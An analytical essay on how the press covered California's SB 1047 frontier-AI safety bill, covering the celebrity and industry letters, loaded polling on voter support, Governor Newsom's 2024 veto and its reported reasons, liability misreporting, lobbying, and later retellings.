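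The comedian Adam Conover urged Newsom to sign the bill, but said in the same video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", though he also thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. Astral Codex Ten, which also supported the bill, thought the union's letter made it sound willing to back "basically any anti-AI legislation".

But it treated the Hollywood letter as a sign of more specific interest in existential risk, and noted that a few people in show business had cared about the subject for years. One was Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an approaching comet. The actor Sean Astin sent Newsom his own detailed letter, arguing that no other bill regulated the largest models. An anonymous person in touch with the signers told Lovely that many of them had read all of SB 1047, but this source was not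 neutral and the claim is impossible to check.

Each account is probably true of some signers. Ball's criticism is also weaker because the signers did not claim to be experts. They relied on the AI employees, much as Nancy Pelosi had relied on Fei-Fei Li. They could offer evidence that people outside the technology industry cared about the bill, although 125 celebrities recruited by a campaign are weak evidence about anybody else.

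Reporters wrote less about how the letter came about. Lovely, citing the same anonymous source, wrote that one of the signers had drafted it "in a sign of genuine enthusiasm". He did not mention Encode Justice's recruiting. Both accounts can be true, since a signer can write a letter that a campaign group then circulates, but readers of The Verge got only the flattering one. Reporters also quoted or named Joseph Gordon-Levitt without mentioning that his wife, Tasha McCauley, had been on the OpenAI board that voted to remove Altman in 2023. Readers would want to know about that connection, though it is not a financial stake like a16z's investment in Li's company.

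### Opponents' letters and a rock song

Opponents were usually more open about who had organised their letters, perhaps because the organisers were well-known institutions. ITPro had named Y Combinator as the author of the founders' letter in June. After the Legislature passed the bill, eight groups, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom for a veto in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which they signed as organisations. They wrote that the bill would do nothing to advance California's lead in AI and "everything to undercut it". That claim leaves out any safety benefit.

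The opponents' numbers were as hard to interpret. CalChamber had promoted a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. It counted the universities, but the number of researchers would have been more informative, since as few as nine people could have represented them all. An appeal headed *Open Letter* was still collecting signatures in mid-September. The page misspelled Wiener's name and had the wrong year, and the appeal seems to have attracted little press attention.

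The opponents' nearest equivalent to a celebrity endorsement was a rock song that Chamber of Progress generated with AI. The Los Angeles Times gave it half a sentence, naming the group and quoting the line "veto the chains that hold us down". That seems like enough coverage, since the song made no argument. Hamill's post about protecting the future had no more content than the song, but it came with a letter that had more to report.

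In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Chamber of Progress argued that the bill had more in common with "Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". The bill's supporters, who had recruited filmmakers, also accused its opponents of confusing films with reality.

### The business lobby's survey

Between May and September, pollsters put voter support for SB 1047 anywhere from 28 to 78 percent. The bill changed during those months, but not nearly enough to explain a 50-point difference, so the polls were weaker evidence of public opinion than they should have been.

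The lowest figure came from a survey of 1,005 likely California voters that Bold Decision conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce from 9 to 12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the questions. Before asking about the bill, the pollsters told people that California had long been a leader in technology, and that AI could bring the state "$400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs" within five years, a large number of jobs for a state of about 39 million people. Respondents then rated how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent called it very or somewhat important.

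The question about SB 1047 came next. It told respondents that:

- the law would set up "a new California state regulatory agency" with power over how companies develop AI models;
- "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats";
- some people thought that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California.

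When asked whether they supported or opposed such a proposal "given everything you just read," 28 percent of respondents supported it, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral.

Some of the question's wording had a basis in the bill's 3 July text, which was current at the time. The bill provided for a new Frontier Model Division, and penalties rose with the cost of training a model, so they could have reached tens of millions of dollars. But most people would not describe a company that had spent over $100 million training one model as a small startup. Penalties were for breaking the bill's safety rules, whether or not anyone had disobeyed a bureaucrat's order. The biggest problem is that the question left out safety tests and all the dangers the bill was supposed to prevent.

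The American Prospect published the wording on 28 August in a story by Lovely, under a headline that accused the technology industry of using a "push poll". Pollsters often reserve that term for campaign calls disguised as surveys, whereas Bold Decision seems to have conducted a real survey with a badly loaded question. Wiener called it the most manipulative push poll question he had ever seen and said that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill. That is arguably true of the amounts in the question, but not of its reference to small startups. A Democratic strategist told Lovely it was surprising that the pollsters had "only managed 46 percent opposition" after such a question.

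The Chamber got its poll figures into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, but published the full questions only later that day, so Politico's readers saw the result before they could find out what people had been asked. Politico also reported that other polls had very different results.

Lovely printed the Chamber's question in full, along with one from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation. He also reported 77 percent support in a poll for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, but he didn't print that poll's question, which was also loaded.

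### The polls with nearly 80 percent support

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) contains that question. In May the firm told 800 likely voters that the proposal would make California companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could take action against a company that failed to do this.

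The question did not suggest that the bill had opponents or costs. It gave people little reason to answer no, so it is mildly surprising that nearly a quarter did not say yes. After hearing more about the bill's main provisions, 82 percent were in favour.

The bill's supporters used almost the same words in September. Economic Security Project Action, an affiliate of one of the sponsors, paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a survey of 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. Seventy-eight percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without an "unsure" option, and 80 percent chose "sign it" and 20 percent "reject it".

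*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from the bill's sponsor Economic Security Project Action, led with the higher figure. It disclosed that the sponsor had commissioned the poll and that the sample was national. But it presented the result as an echo of the 77 percent in California, without telling readers that both firms had asked nearly the same question. The polls shared the same flaw, so they do not confirm each other. Both polls' descriptions of the bill also referred to "California companies", the same error that Tech.co made about the bill's reach.

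The summary in these questions was much closer to the bill than the Chamber's. It left out the audits and the $100 million threshold, but the tests, the safeguards and the attorney general's role it described were all in the bill. These polls show that most voters liked the idea of the bill, but not how many would still have liked it after hearing a good case against it.

### A question that both sides wrote

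After critics complained about the earlier polls, Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote a set of questions with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson. They put the questions to 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September.

According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the first question described the bill's safety protocols, audits, compliance certificates, state board and civil lawsuits. It then gave each side's argument. Opponents feared "centralization of power within the AI industry", particularly through harm to open-source AI. Supporters feared that people would use future models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

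This was the fairest wording of the three, though the first question presented the opponents' case much as Ball did, in terms of open source and competition, and left out jobs and companies leaving the state. Later questions included more of the case against the bill, and supporters' lead shrank each time. One added the arguments that lawmakers should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. Another listed well-known people and groups on each side and included the warning that burdensome rules would hurt startups and innovation.

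| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Who answered | What the question included | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | Likely California voters | Supporters' description only | 77% | Not published |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | Likely California voters | Opponents' description only | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | Registered voters nationally | Supporters' description only | 78% | 12% |
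| AIPI and Ball, first question | 13–14 September | Likely California voters | Provisions and one argument from each side | 62% | 25% |
| Same survey, fuller arguments | 13–14 September | The same people | More of the opponents' case | 54% | 28% |
| Same survey, endorsers named | 13–14 September | The same people | Names and arguments on each side | 48% | 33% |

The last three rows are the most informative because the same people answered all three questions. The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 15. The final question listed Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Musk, the Los Angeles Times and a large union as supporters, and Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and many startups and investors as opponents. This was the only poll that measured anything like the effect of endorsements, and it gives no sign that they helped the bill with voters. But the question also introduced new arguments, so the names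 may not have caused the drop.

An earlier AIPI survey had shown that support could be soft in another way. AIPI's *New Poll* announced in July that 59 percent of California voters supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it, but in the full results, AIPI (2024) reported that only 47 percent would vote for it. Approving of a bill in a survey doesn't commit people to anything, and they may be a bit more careful when they imagine voting on it.

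Wording also explains why the polls seem to disagree about who should regulate AI. The Chamber's pollsters asked whether AI policy was best made at the federal or the state level, and voters chose federal by 51 percent to 25. Ball and Colson asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive or leave the matter to the federal government, and voters chose California by 47 percent to 34. Someone could sensibly choose the federal government in the first poll and California in the second. Newsom's decision was closer to the second question, since Congress had not passed a law.

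### Which figures reached readers

The press cited the 77 percent figure for the longest time. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported it on 21 June and said that the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, had paid for the poll, but did not give the poll question. In August The American Prospect repeated the figure alongside AIPI results of 59, 65 and 70 percent. The Chamber's poll result of 46 percent opposed appeared in Politico's newsletter, and then in Lovely's story as an example of bad polling.

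The jointly worded poll and YouGov's national poll were both available for the last two weeks of the debate. When Newsom had less than a week left to decide, the Los Angeles Times and The Verge published stories about the Hollywood letter, but neither cited a poll on the bill. They missed an opportunity to examine whether concern about AI reached beyond the industry. They could have compared the letter's 125 famous signatories with the jointly worded poll, in which 1,018 voters answered a question that one of the bill's sharpest critics had helped write.

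Academics at three California universities surveyed 1,685 likely voters about the bill from 12 to 25 September, without money from either side's campaign. USC's *State poll* (2024) found that 56.9 percent supported the bill and 14.7 percent opposed it, which leaves more than a quarter undecided. The undecided share may be the most realistic figure in any of these polls, since few people follow state legislation. Korte and Gardiner reported the results as a Politico exclusive on 30 September, the day after the veto, in *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (2024).

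## 29 September 2024: how the veto was reported and who was said to have won

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September, a day before his deadline. He had voiced doubts about the bill twelve days earlier at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. On stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, he signed several bills against election deepfakes, conceded that this was a bit of a "stunt", and then discussed SB 1047.

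Newsom was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. A San Francisco Chronicle story, which Government Technology ran as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, reported a narrower worry about the chilling effect "on the open source community that legislation could have". He described the bills he had signed that day as "surgical", contrasted them with SB 1047, and asked which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

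By then the open-source worry was mostly about liability, since the final text no longer required developers to be able to shut down other people's copies of a model. The Chronicle's reporter explained that many startups build on free models such as Meta's Llama, and that Meta and the startups objected to being held liable for what a program might do when someone else used it. Newsom said he was "processing that."

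### Too narrow and too broad

Newsom (2024) gave a different main reason in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, arguing that a model's size is the wrong test. He told the state senators that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

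The objections that the bill was too narrow and too broad are compatible if a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. SB 1047 would not have covered a cheap model trained on genetic data, even if that model could help somebody design a pathogen. But a company that spent $150 million on a model and used it only to summarise emails would have needed a safety plan and an annual audit. A law that regulated how people use AI might avoid both results.

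The complaint about basic functions is about half right when checked against the bill's text. The duties applied regardless of where a developer deployed its model, but they did depend on what the model could do, in particular whether it could help cause mass casualties. A developer who releases a general-purpose model can't make sure that people use it only for emails. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made a similar argument in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the alternative to safe development was to let companies develop dangerous systems and then restrict what people may do with them, "with no way to enforce that on users".

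The veto message is harder to reconcile with Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce. It contains nothing about open source or startups, and only two clauses about harm to innovation. If small models are as dangerous as he suggested, the obvious remedy is to regulate them. Startups, universities and open-source developers build those models, and such a law could easily discourage them more than SB 1047 would have. Legislators had added the $100 million threshold in June, after critics worried about small developers, and Newsom now gave the bill's focus on expensive models as a reason to reject it. He may have wanted light rules for risky uses and none for development, which would be consistent, but he didn't describe such a law.

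Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. He cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute but called its parent agency the National Institute of "Science" and Technology instead of "Standards" and Technology.

Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarised Newsom's criticism as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" and called any suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence "patently absurd". Reporters passed over this response to Newsom's reasons. The Associated Press, NPR, the Los Angeles Times, Fortune and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* quoted him instead on the "setback", the "missed opportunity" or the lack of binding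 rules.

### How reporters summarised his reasons

News stories summarized Newsom's veto message in opposite ways. The headline of *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), from the legal news site JURIST, contradicted its first sentence, which said that Newsom had found the bill "insufficiently broad". Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported in Fortune that he had called it too broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported his objection that it targeted only large and expensive models. Fortune and the Los Angeles Times also quoted his line about basic functions, so readers could have noticed the tension, but neither reporter pointed it out.

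CalMatters did better in a story that the local news site Lookout carried. It listed four reasons for the veto: the risk to innovation, the bill's focus on large models, its lack of attention to how people used them, and the lack of an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But it repeated Newsom's mistake about the name of the federal agency.

Two national outlets attributed reasons to Newsom that he had not given in his veto message. NPR, in a story carried by MPR News, reported that he had noted requirements that "would have been onerous for the state's leading artificial intelligence companies". The Associated Press, in a story ABC News published as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, reported him as saying that the bill could have hurt the "homegrown industry" with rigid requirements. Both paraphrases are closer to his comments at Dreamforce.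 NPR also wrote that he thought "smaller upstarts could prove to be just as disruptive", although he had written about how dangerous smaller models could be. NPR printed the correct quotation directly below.

The opening sentence of Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (2024) is ambiguous. It reports that Newsom vetoed the bill after objections from the industry, "saying it could drive AI companies from the state", where "saying" could refer to either Newsom or the industry. The industry made that argument, and Newsom's veto message does not predict that companies would leave. The next sentence quotes him, but a reader who stopped at the first could have mistaken the industry's argument for the governor's official reason.

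Bloomberg's story on the veto, which West Hawaii Today ran as *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), was unusual in reporting that Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on the need to act before a catastrophe. Newsom did write this, and it made his decision more puzzling.

### The headlines

The table below sorts fifteen headlines from the veto and its immediate aftermath by what each suggests about the result. A headline counts as neutral if it gives the decision without a winner, a loser or one side's argument. Some of the sorting is debatable. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024), from the technology site SiliconANGLE, calls the bill divisive without specifying who was divided. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds only the bill's purpose, though a veto of something that "aims to prevent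 AI disasters" sounds like bad news. KQED's *California Blinks* more clearly suggests that the state backed down.

The opinion pieces are Lovely's article in Jacobin, Gorrell's *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley* in Pirate Wires, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and *California’s Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill* from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site.

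| Type | Outlet | Headline | Suggested result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Associated Press, on ABC News | California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures | Neutral |
| National | Reuters | California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill | Neutral |
| National | Axios | Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill | Neutral |
| National | Bloomberg, in West Hawaii Today | Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill | Neutral |
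| National | NPR, on MPR News | California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley | Industry divided |
| National | Fortune, Brice | … vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called an innovation killer | Win for the industry, by implication |
| National | Politico, Korte and Gardiner | California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now | Loss for safety, by implication |
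| Trade | SiliconANGLE | California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047 | Industry divided, loosely |
| Trade | Engadget | California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters | Loss for safety, by implication |
| California | Los Angeles Times | Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley | Win for the industry, by implication |
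| California | KQED | California Blinks: Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Catastrophic Harms | Loss for safety |
| Opinion | Pirate Wires, Gorrell | Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley | Win for the industry |
| Opinion | Jacobin, Lovely | With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy | Win for the industry |
| Opinion | Transformer | Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires | Win for the industry |
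| Opinion | NewsBusters | California's Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill | Loss for Google |

None of the eleven news headlines used the word "win", but commentators did, and the bill's opponents and supporters agreed that Silicon Valley had won. Pirate Wires was pleased, while Jacobin and Transformer were appalled.

NPR described Silicon Valley as "divided" in its headline, while the Los Angeles Times wrote without qualification that it "opposed" the bill. SiliconANGLE summarized the veto more accurately than most outlets that day, reporting in its first sentence that Newsom had sided with "most though not all" of Silicon Valley and with several leading Democrats.

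Gorrell's account of the bill was much less reliable than his headline. He described its "early versions," which included a new agency and the threat of perjury, but did not say that legislators had removed both in August or describe the version that Newsom vetoed.

### "Another win" for big technology companies

The Associated Press used a neutral headline, but in the second sentence of the story it called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in the industry. In the eighteenth paragraph, the reporter wrote in her own voice that the veto "marks another win in California for big tech companies and AI developers".

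As evidence, she noted that many of those companies had spent a year lobbying against AI regulation alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, and that two other sweeping AI bills had failed in August after opposition from the industry and others. She could also have cited the industry's reactions, which suggest it saw the veto as a win. In statements printed by Axios, Google thanked Newsom for "helping California continue to lead", and OpenAI said it appreciated his commitment to the state's role in AI. Marc Andreessen of a16z thanked him on X for siding with "economic growth" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

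The veto was a "win" for Google, Meta and OpenAI, but "AI developers" is too broad. Anthropic was one of the most important developers in the state, and the Associated Press itself had listed it, with Elon Musk, among the bill's proponents. On the day of the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "a promising first step" in a post that KQED quoted. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog misreported the company's position, writing that Anthropic had opposed the bill and lobbied to kill it.

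The veto was also a win for the startups, academics and Democratic members of Congress who had asked for it. Nine days later, Roll Call called the bill's critics "eclectic". Its main example was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out people who build on open source, including universities and nonprofits. He also wanted California to regulate AI, but in a different way. It would be odd to call Mozilla big tech or to treat its interests as the same as Google's.

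Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling small entrepreneurs and academia, "not big tech", to dominate. Axios printed her statement, followed by one from the nonprofit Accountable Tech that called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Both were predictions about who would gain without a law, and reporters could not have verified either that Sunday evening. But big tech companies had lobbied for the veto, and Pelosi did not explain in her statement why they would do so if it would keep them from dominating.

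NewsBusters said the bill favoured Google because its rivals "like OpenAI, Meta and X" offered open-source AI that the bill would have targeted. But OpenAI's ChatGPT was not open source, as Roll Call noted when it contrasted it with Llama, and Google had opposed the bill.

The Associated Press reported that a bill requiring developers to label AI-generated content had died, but did not mention that Newsom had signed a similar bill, SB 942. It requires developers of large generative systems to put information about a work's origin into the content and to offer a tool for identifying that content. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published with the veto, lists SB 942 and a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. CalMatters reported both laws. The governor's office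 gave the total as 17 AI bills in 30 days, a figure that Fortune and KQED repeated, but its list has 18 entries.

The Associated Press mentioned the laws on election deepfakes and performers' likenesses. Those laws constrained the use of AI more than its development, so they don't contradict the reporter's claim about developers. A better counterexample is a law Newsom signed the same year to limit "addictive feeds" for children. The Los Angeles Times reported on 30 September that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, trade groups that had also opposed SB 1047, fought that law and lost. The big companies' victory on frontier AI did not end the matter. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) reported that Newsom had a new bill on his desk that he thought struck "the right balance".

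At the end of its story, the Associated Press disclosed that it had a licensing and technology agreement giving OpenAI access to part of its text archives. KQED kept the notice when it ran much the same story under the title *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. The disclosure was good practice, but oddly, the story never named OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. It mentioned the company only as the former employer of Daniel Kokotajlo, who supported the bill, so readers weren't told why the agreement might matter. There is no sign that the agreement softened the reporting. The story called the veto "another win" for big technology companies, a description OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen.

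### What companies would have been liable for

NPR said the bill "would have made tech companies legally liable for harms caused by AI models". Several outlets used similar shorthand, and NPR's was the shortest. It leaves out most of the conditions in the final text, above all that a developer would be liable only if it had broken one of the bill's rules.

Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly and takes reasonable care over safeguards, but a criminal still uses the model to attack a power grid. The developer would be liable under NPR's description but would have had a good defence under the bill. If another developer skipped the tests and no harm followed, it would not be liable under NPR's description, but the bill would have allowed the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. If a model that cost $5 million to train injured someone by giving them terrible medical advice,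 its developer would be liable under NPR's description. The bill would not have applied, so the injured person would have had to rely on existing law.

| Account of liability | Must the company have broken a safety duty? | What harm must follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Yes | For penalties, death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat; for an injunction, none |
| NPR, on MPR News | Not mentioned | Any harm |
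| Los Angeles Times and KQED | Not mentioned | Harm or an imminent threat |
| Roll Call | Not mentioned | Catastrophic harm |
| Bloomberg, 17 September | Yes | "Major harm" |
| Bloomberg, in West Hawaii Today | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Lovely | Yes | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage |
| Transformer | Yes | Harm, with no minimum |

Omitting the duty is the most serious of these errors, because it makes a rule against carelessness look like one that holds developers liable even when they were careful. Much of the opposition to the bill in August was based on that confusion. NPR, the Los Angeles Times, KQED and Roll Call all stated their versions as fact (grade 1).

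The Los Angeles Times and KQED also wrote, in identical sentences, that the state could hold developers liable for models "they directly control". In the final text, that limit applied only to the duty to be able to shut a model down. Developers still had to take reasonable care over copies that other people had downloaded and cheaply modified, which was what open-source developers feared most. Both outlets therefore made the bill seem stricter about fault and more lenient on open models than it was.

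Surman complained to Roll Call about those copies, saying that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could be liable if somebody else modified the model and caused harm. The reporter printed no reply (grade 2). Surman was right that other people's modifications could create legal trouble for the original developer, but a developer who had taken reasonable care against them would not have broken the rule.

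The supporters' shorthand was also inaccurate. Lovely included the condition about inadequate safeguards but set the threshold for harm too high, at a disaster. Wiener had encouraged this error. In September the Chronicle reported him as saying that the attorney general would go after only AI programs that caused catastrophic harms, such as damage above $500 million, but the bill allowed penalties for much less harm.

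Bloomberg's veto story described liability briefly and accurately, saying that the attorney general could have sued companies that "weren't in compliance with the bill". The Associated Press avoided inaccuracy by not mentioning liability, which is a big omission in a story about why companies had fought so hard. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, for Lawfare, wrote that the bill would impose "a form of liability", which is true but not very helpful.

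### Donors, lobbyists and Newsom's stated reason

Most first-day stories quoted Newsom's veto message and mentioned that companies had lobbied him, but didn't say whether the lobbying had influenced his decision. Bloomberg repeated that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z had registered lobbyists. KQED wrote that "industry insiders on both sides" had lobbied the governor's office heavily, as had members of Congress and the celebrities who had signed the Hollywood letter.

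The Los Angeles Times published the most detailed account on 30 September. It reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and the investor Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state between January and June. Benioff, who hosted Newsom at Dreamforce, was godfather to Newsom's oldest child. The newspaper also described Newsom listening backstage at the conference as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign, one saying "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not".

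The lobbying figure is limited evidence of influence. It covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, as the reporter made clear, and it stopped three months before the veto. The donations were three years old and showed that Newsom had friends in the industry, which nobody disputed. He had also vetoed a union-backed bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, for the second year running, which was further evidence of a pattern of siding with the industry. But he had signed the law on children's feeds over the industry's objections. CalMatters recalled that he had once vetoed limits on armed robots even though a leading robot maker had co-sponsored the bill.

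Transformer was more direct. It wrote that Conway, a donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi who owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had "reportedly" lobbied hard against the bill, and that a16z had hired a confidant of Newsom's, Jason Kinney. It concluded that Newsom's presidential ambitions had made him unwilling to offend these people. That is possible, but hiring a lobbyist shows only that a16z wanted to influence Newsom. Conway's stake in Anthropic also doesn't fit well with the idea that investors were protecting their companies, because Anthropic's chief executive had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

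Gorrell looked at the supporters' money instead. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism. That movement tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. He also recalled a July report by Pirate Wires that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had launched Gray Swan, an AI safety compliance company that might have profited from the bill. Hendrycks said a week after the report that he would give up his stake. This was a legitimate conflict-of-interest story, and the national reports of the veto left it out.

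Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED he doubted that many people in Sacramento had the technical knowledge to predict what the bill would do. He suggested that, with so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, they might have decided a veto was safer. In that case, the lobbying would have worked without anyone buying influence. This explanation also fits Newsom's remark that the decision might depend on the last person to call him.

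Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own while the bill went through the Legislature. If Newsom's real objection was to the size test, he could have raised it months earlier, when legislators were rewriting the thresholds. KQED did not print a response from the governor's office. CalMatters reported, however, that Newsom had warned publicly at a symposium in May that he didn't want to overregulate the industry.

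### Fei-Fei Li's new role

With the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI. They were Li, whom the governor's office called the "godmother of AI"; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. His office did not mention that Li had campaigned against the bill.

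The Associated Press wrote, "Li opposed the AI safety proposal." Brice also mentioned her opposition in Fortune. Axios repeated the "godmother" title without mentioning that she had opposed the bill. Bloomberg called her an "AI scholar and entrepreneur", so readers might have guessed that she had a business interest but not that she had taken a side.

Several outlets did not name Li. The Los Angeles Times wrote of "leaders in the field" in both of its stories, and the version of the Reuters report on CNN's site referred to "leading experts". NPR, CalMatters and KQED's main story did not mention any of the three advisers. KQED's other story, from the Associated Press, mentioned Li and her opposition.

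Li's selection was not improper. She had offered in August to work with Wiener on a different law, and a governor who has just rejected a bill will naturally turn to people who shared some of his doubts. But her selection was also the best available clue to what kind of law he might accept, and readers missed that clue when stories described her only as an expert and left out her doubts about the bill. The four stories that named her also gave a lopsided picture of the panel, because none of them mentioned Cuéllar or Chayes. Fortune described a task force "led by" Li, although the governor's office had given all three the same role.

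## October 2024 to 2026: how the fight was retold and who faulted the coverage

In the week after the veto, Ng (2024) wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He called SB 1047 "anti-innovation" and wanted regulation based on "science, not science-fiction". In his view, the bill wrongly regulated technology instead of its applications, and would have been confusing and expensive to follow without making anyone safer. He did not name any of its requirements. He also quoted Newsom's veto message selectively, welcoming the complaint that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading but leaving out the warning that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as big ones. That warning is awkward for an advocate of open source because it is a reason to regulate more developers.

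Astral Codex Ten covered only the political fight and told the losing side's story, mostly from anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. It described SB 1047 as forcing companies to reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes", although the bill's definition of critical harm began at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, a miscount that Wiener's office had published. It also wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support", but Wiener said a year later that the company had never formally supported the bill.

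The most accurate early account was *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 8 October. Kohler and Klaus correctly stated that the shutdown duty covered only models within a developer's control, and they explained that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. They objected to casting the bill as a zero-sum trade-off between innovation and regulation. They argued that both sides mostly wanted innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how near the dangers were. They wanted opponents to state how severe, likely and imminent they expected the harms to be, and supporters to state how far they would slow development to prevent them, questions few reporters had asked anyone in 2024.

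Kohler and Klaus mentioned Newsom's new effort to design guardrails but did not say that Carnegie's own president, Tino Cuéllar, was one of the three experts Newsom had chosen for it.

Michaël Trazzi released a 30-minute documentary in 2025. He focused on the story of the bill and cut interviews about its substance, including one with a critic who wanted to regulate applications and one with a legal scholar who thought the bill too weak. He traced the open-source argument from a16z through Fei-Fei Li to Congress, though the dates only partly support that path. But at a party celebrating the veto, he met many startup founders who were sincerely worried about open source, which makes it harder to believe that investors invented the concern.

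By September 2025 Wiener had another bill awaiting Newsom's signature, SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety information. In 2024 he had mocked Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), he called the veto message "very comprehensive and thoughtful", perhaps out of diplomacy, since he needed Newsom to sign the new bill. He also described SB 1047 as "more of a liability bill". This was a concession, because a16z's lawyer had accused him in 2024 of claiming that the bill created no new liability for startups.

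### Who killed the bill

Later writers disagreed about who had defeated SB 1047. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024), published in Fortune in December 2024, described Casado as coming off a "winning crusade" against the bill. Astral Codex Ten described a16z as the loudest opponent but suggested it may not have had the most political clout. It pointed to the investor Ron Conway, who had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 recall of Newsom and had given $200,000 to that campaign.

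Ng credited eight people by name, most of them investors or researchers. Ng, an ally of Li, wrote that she and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians", so by his account she did more than write an article.

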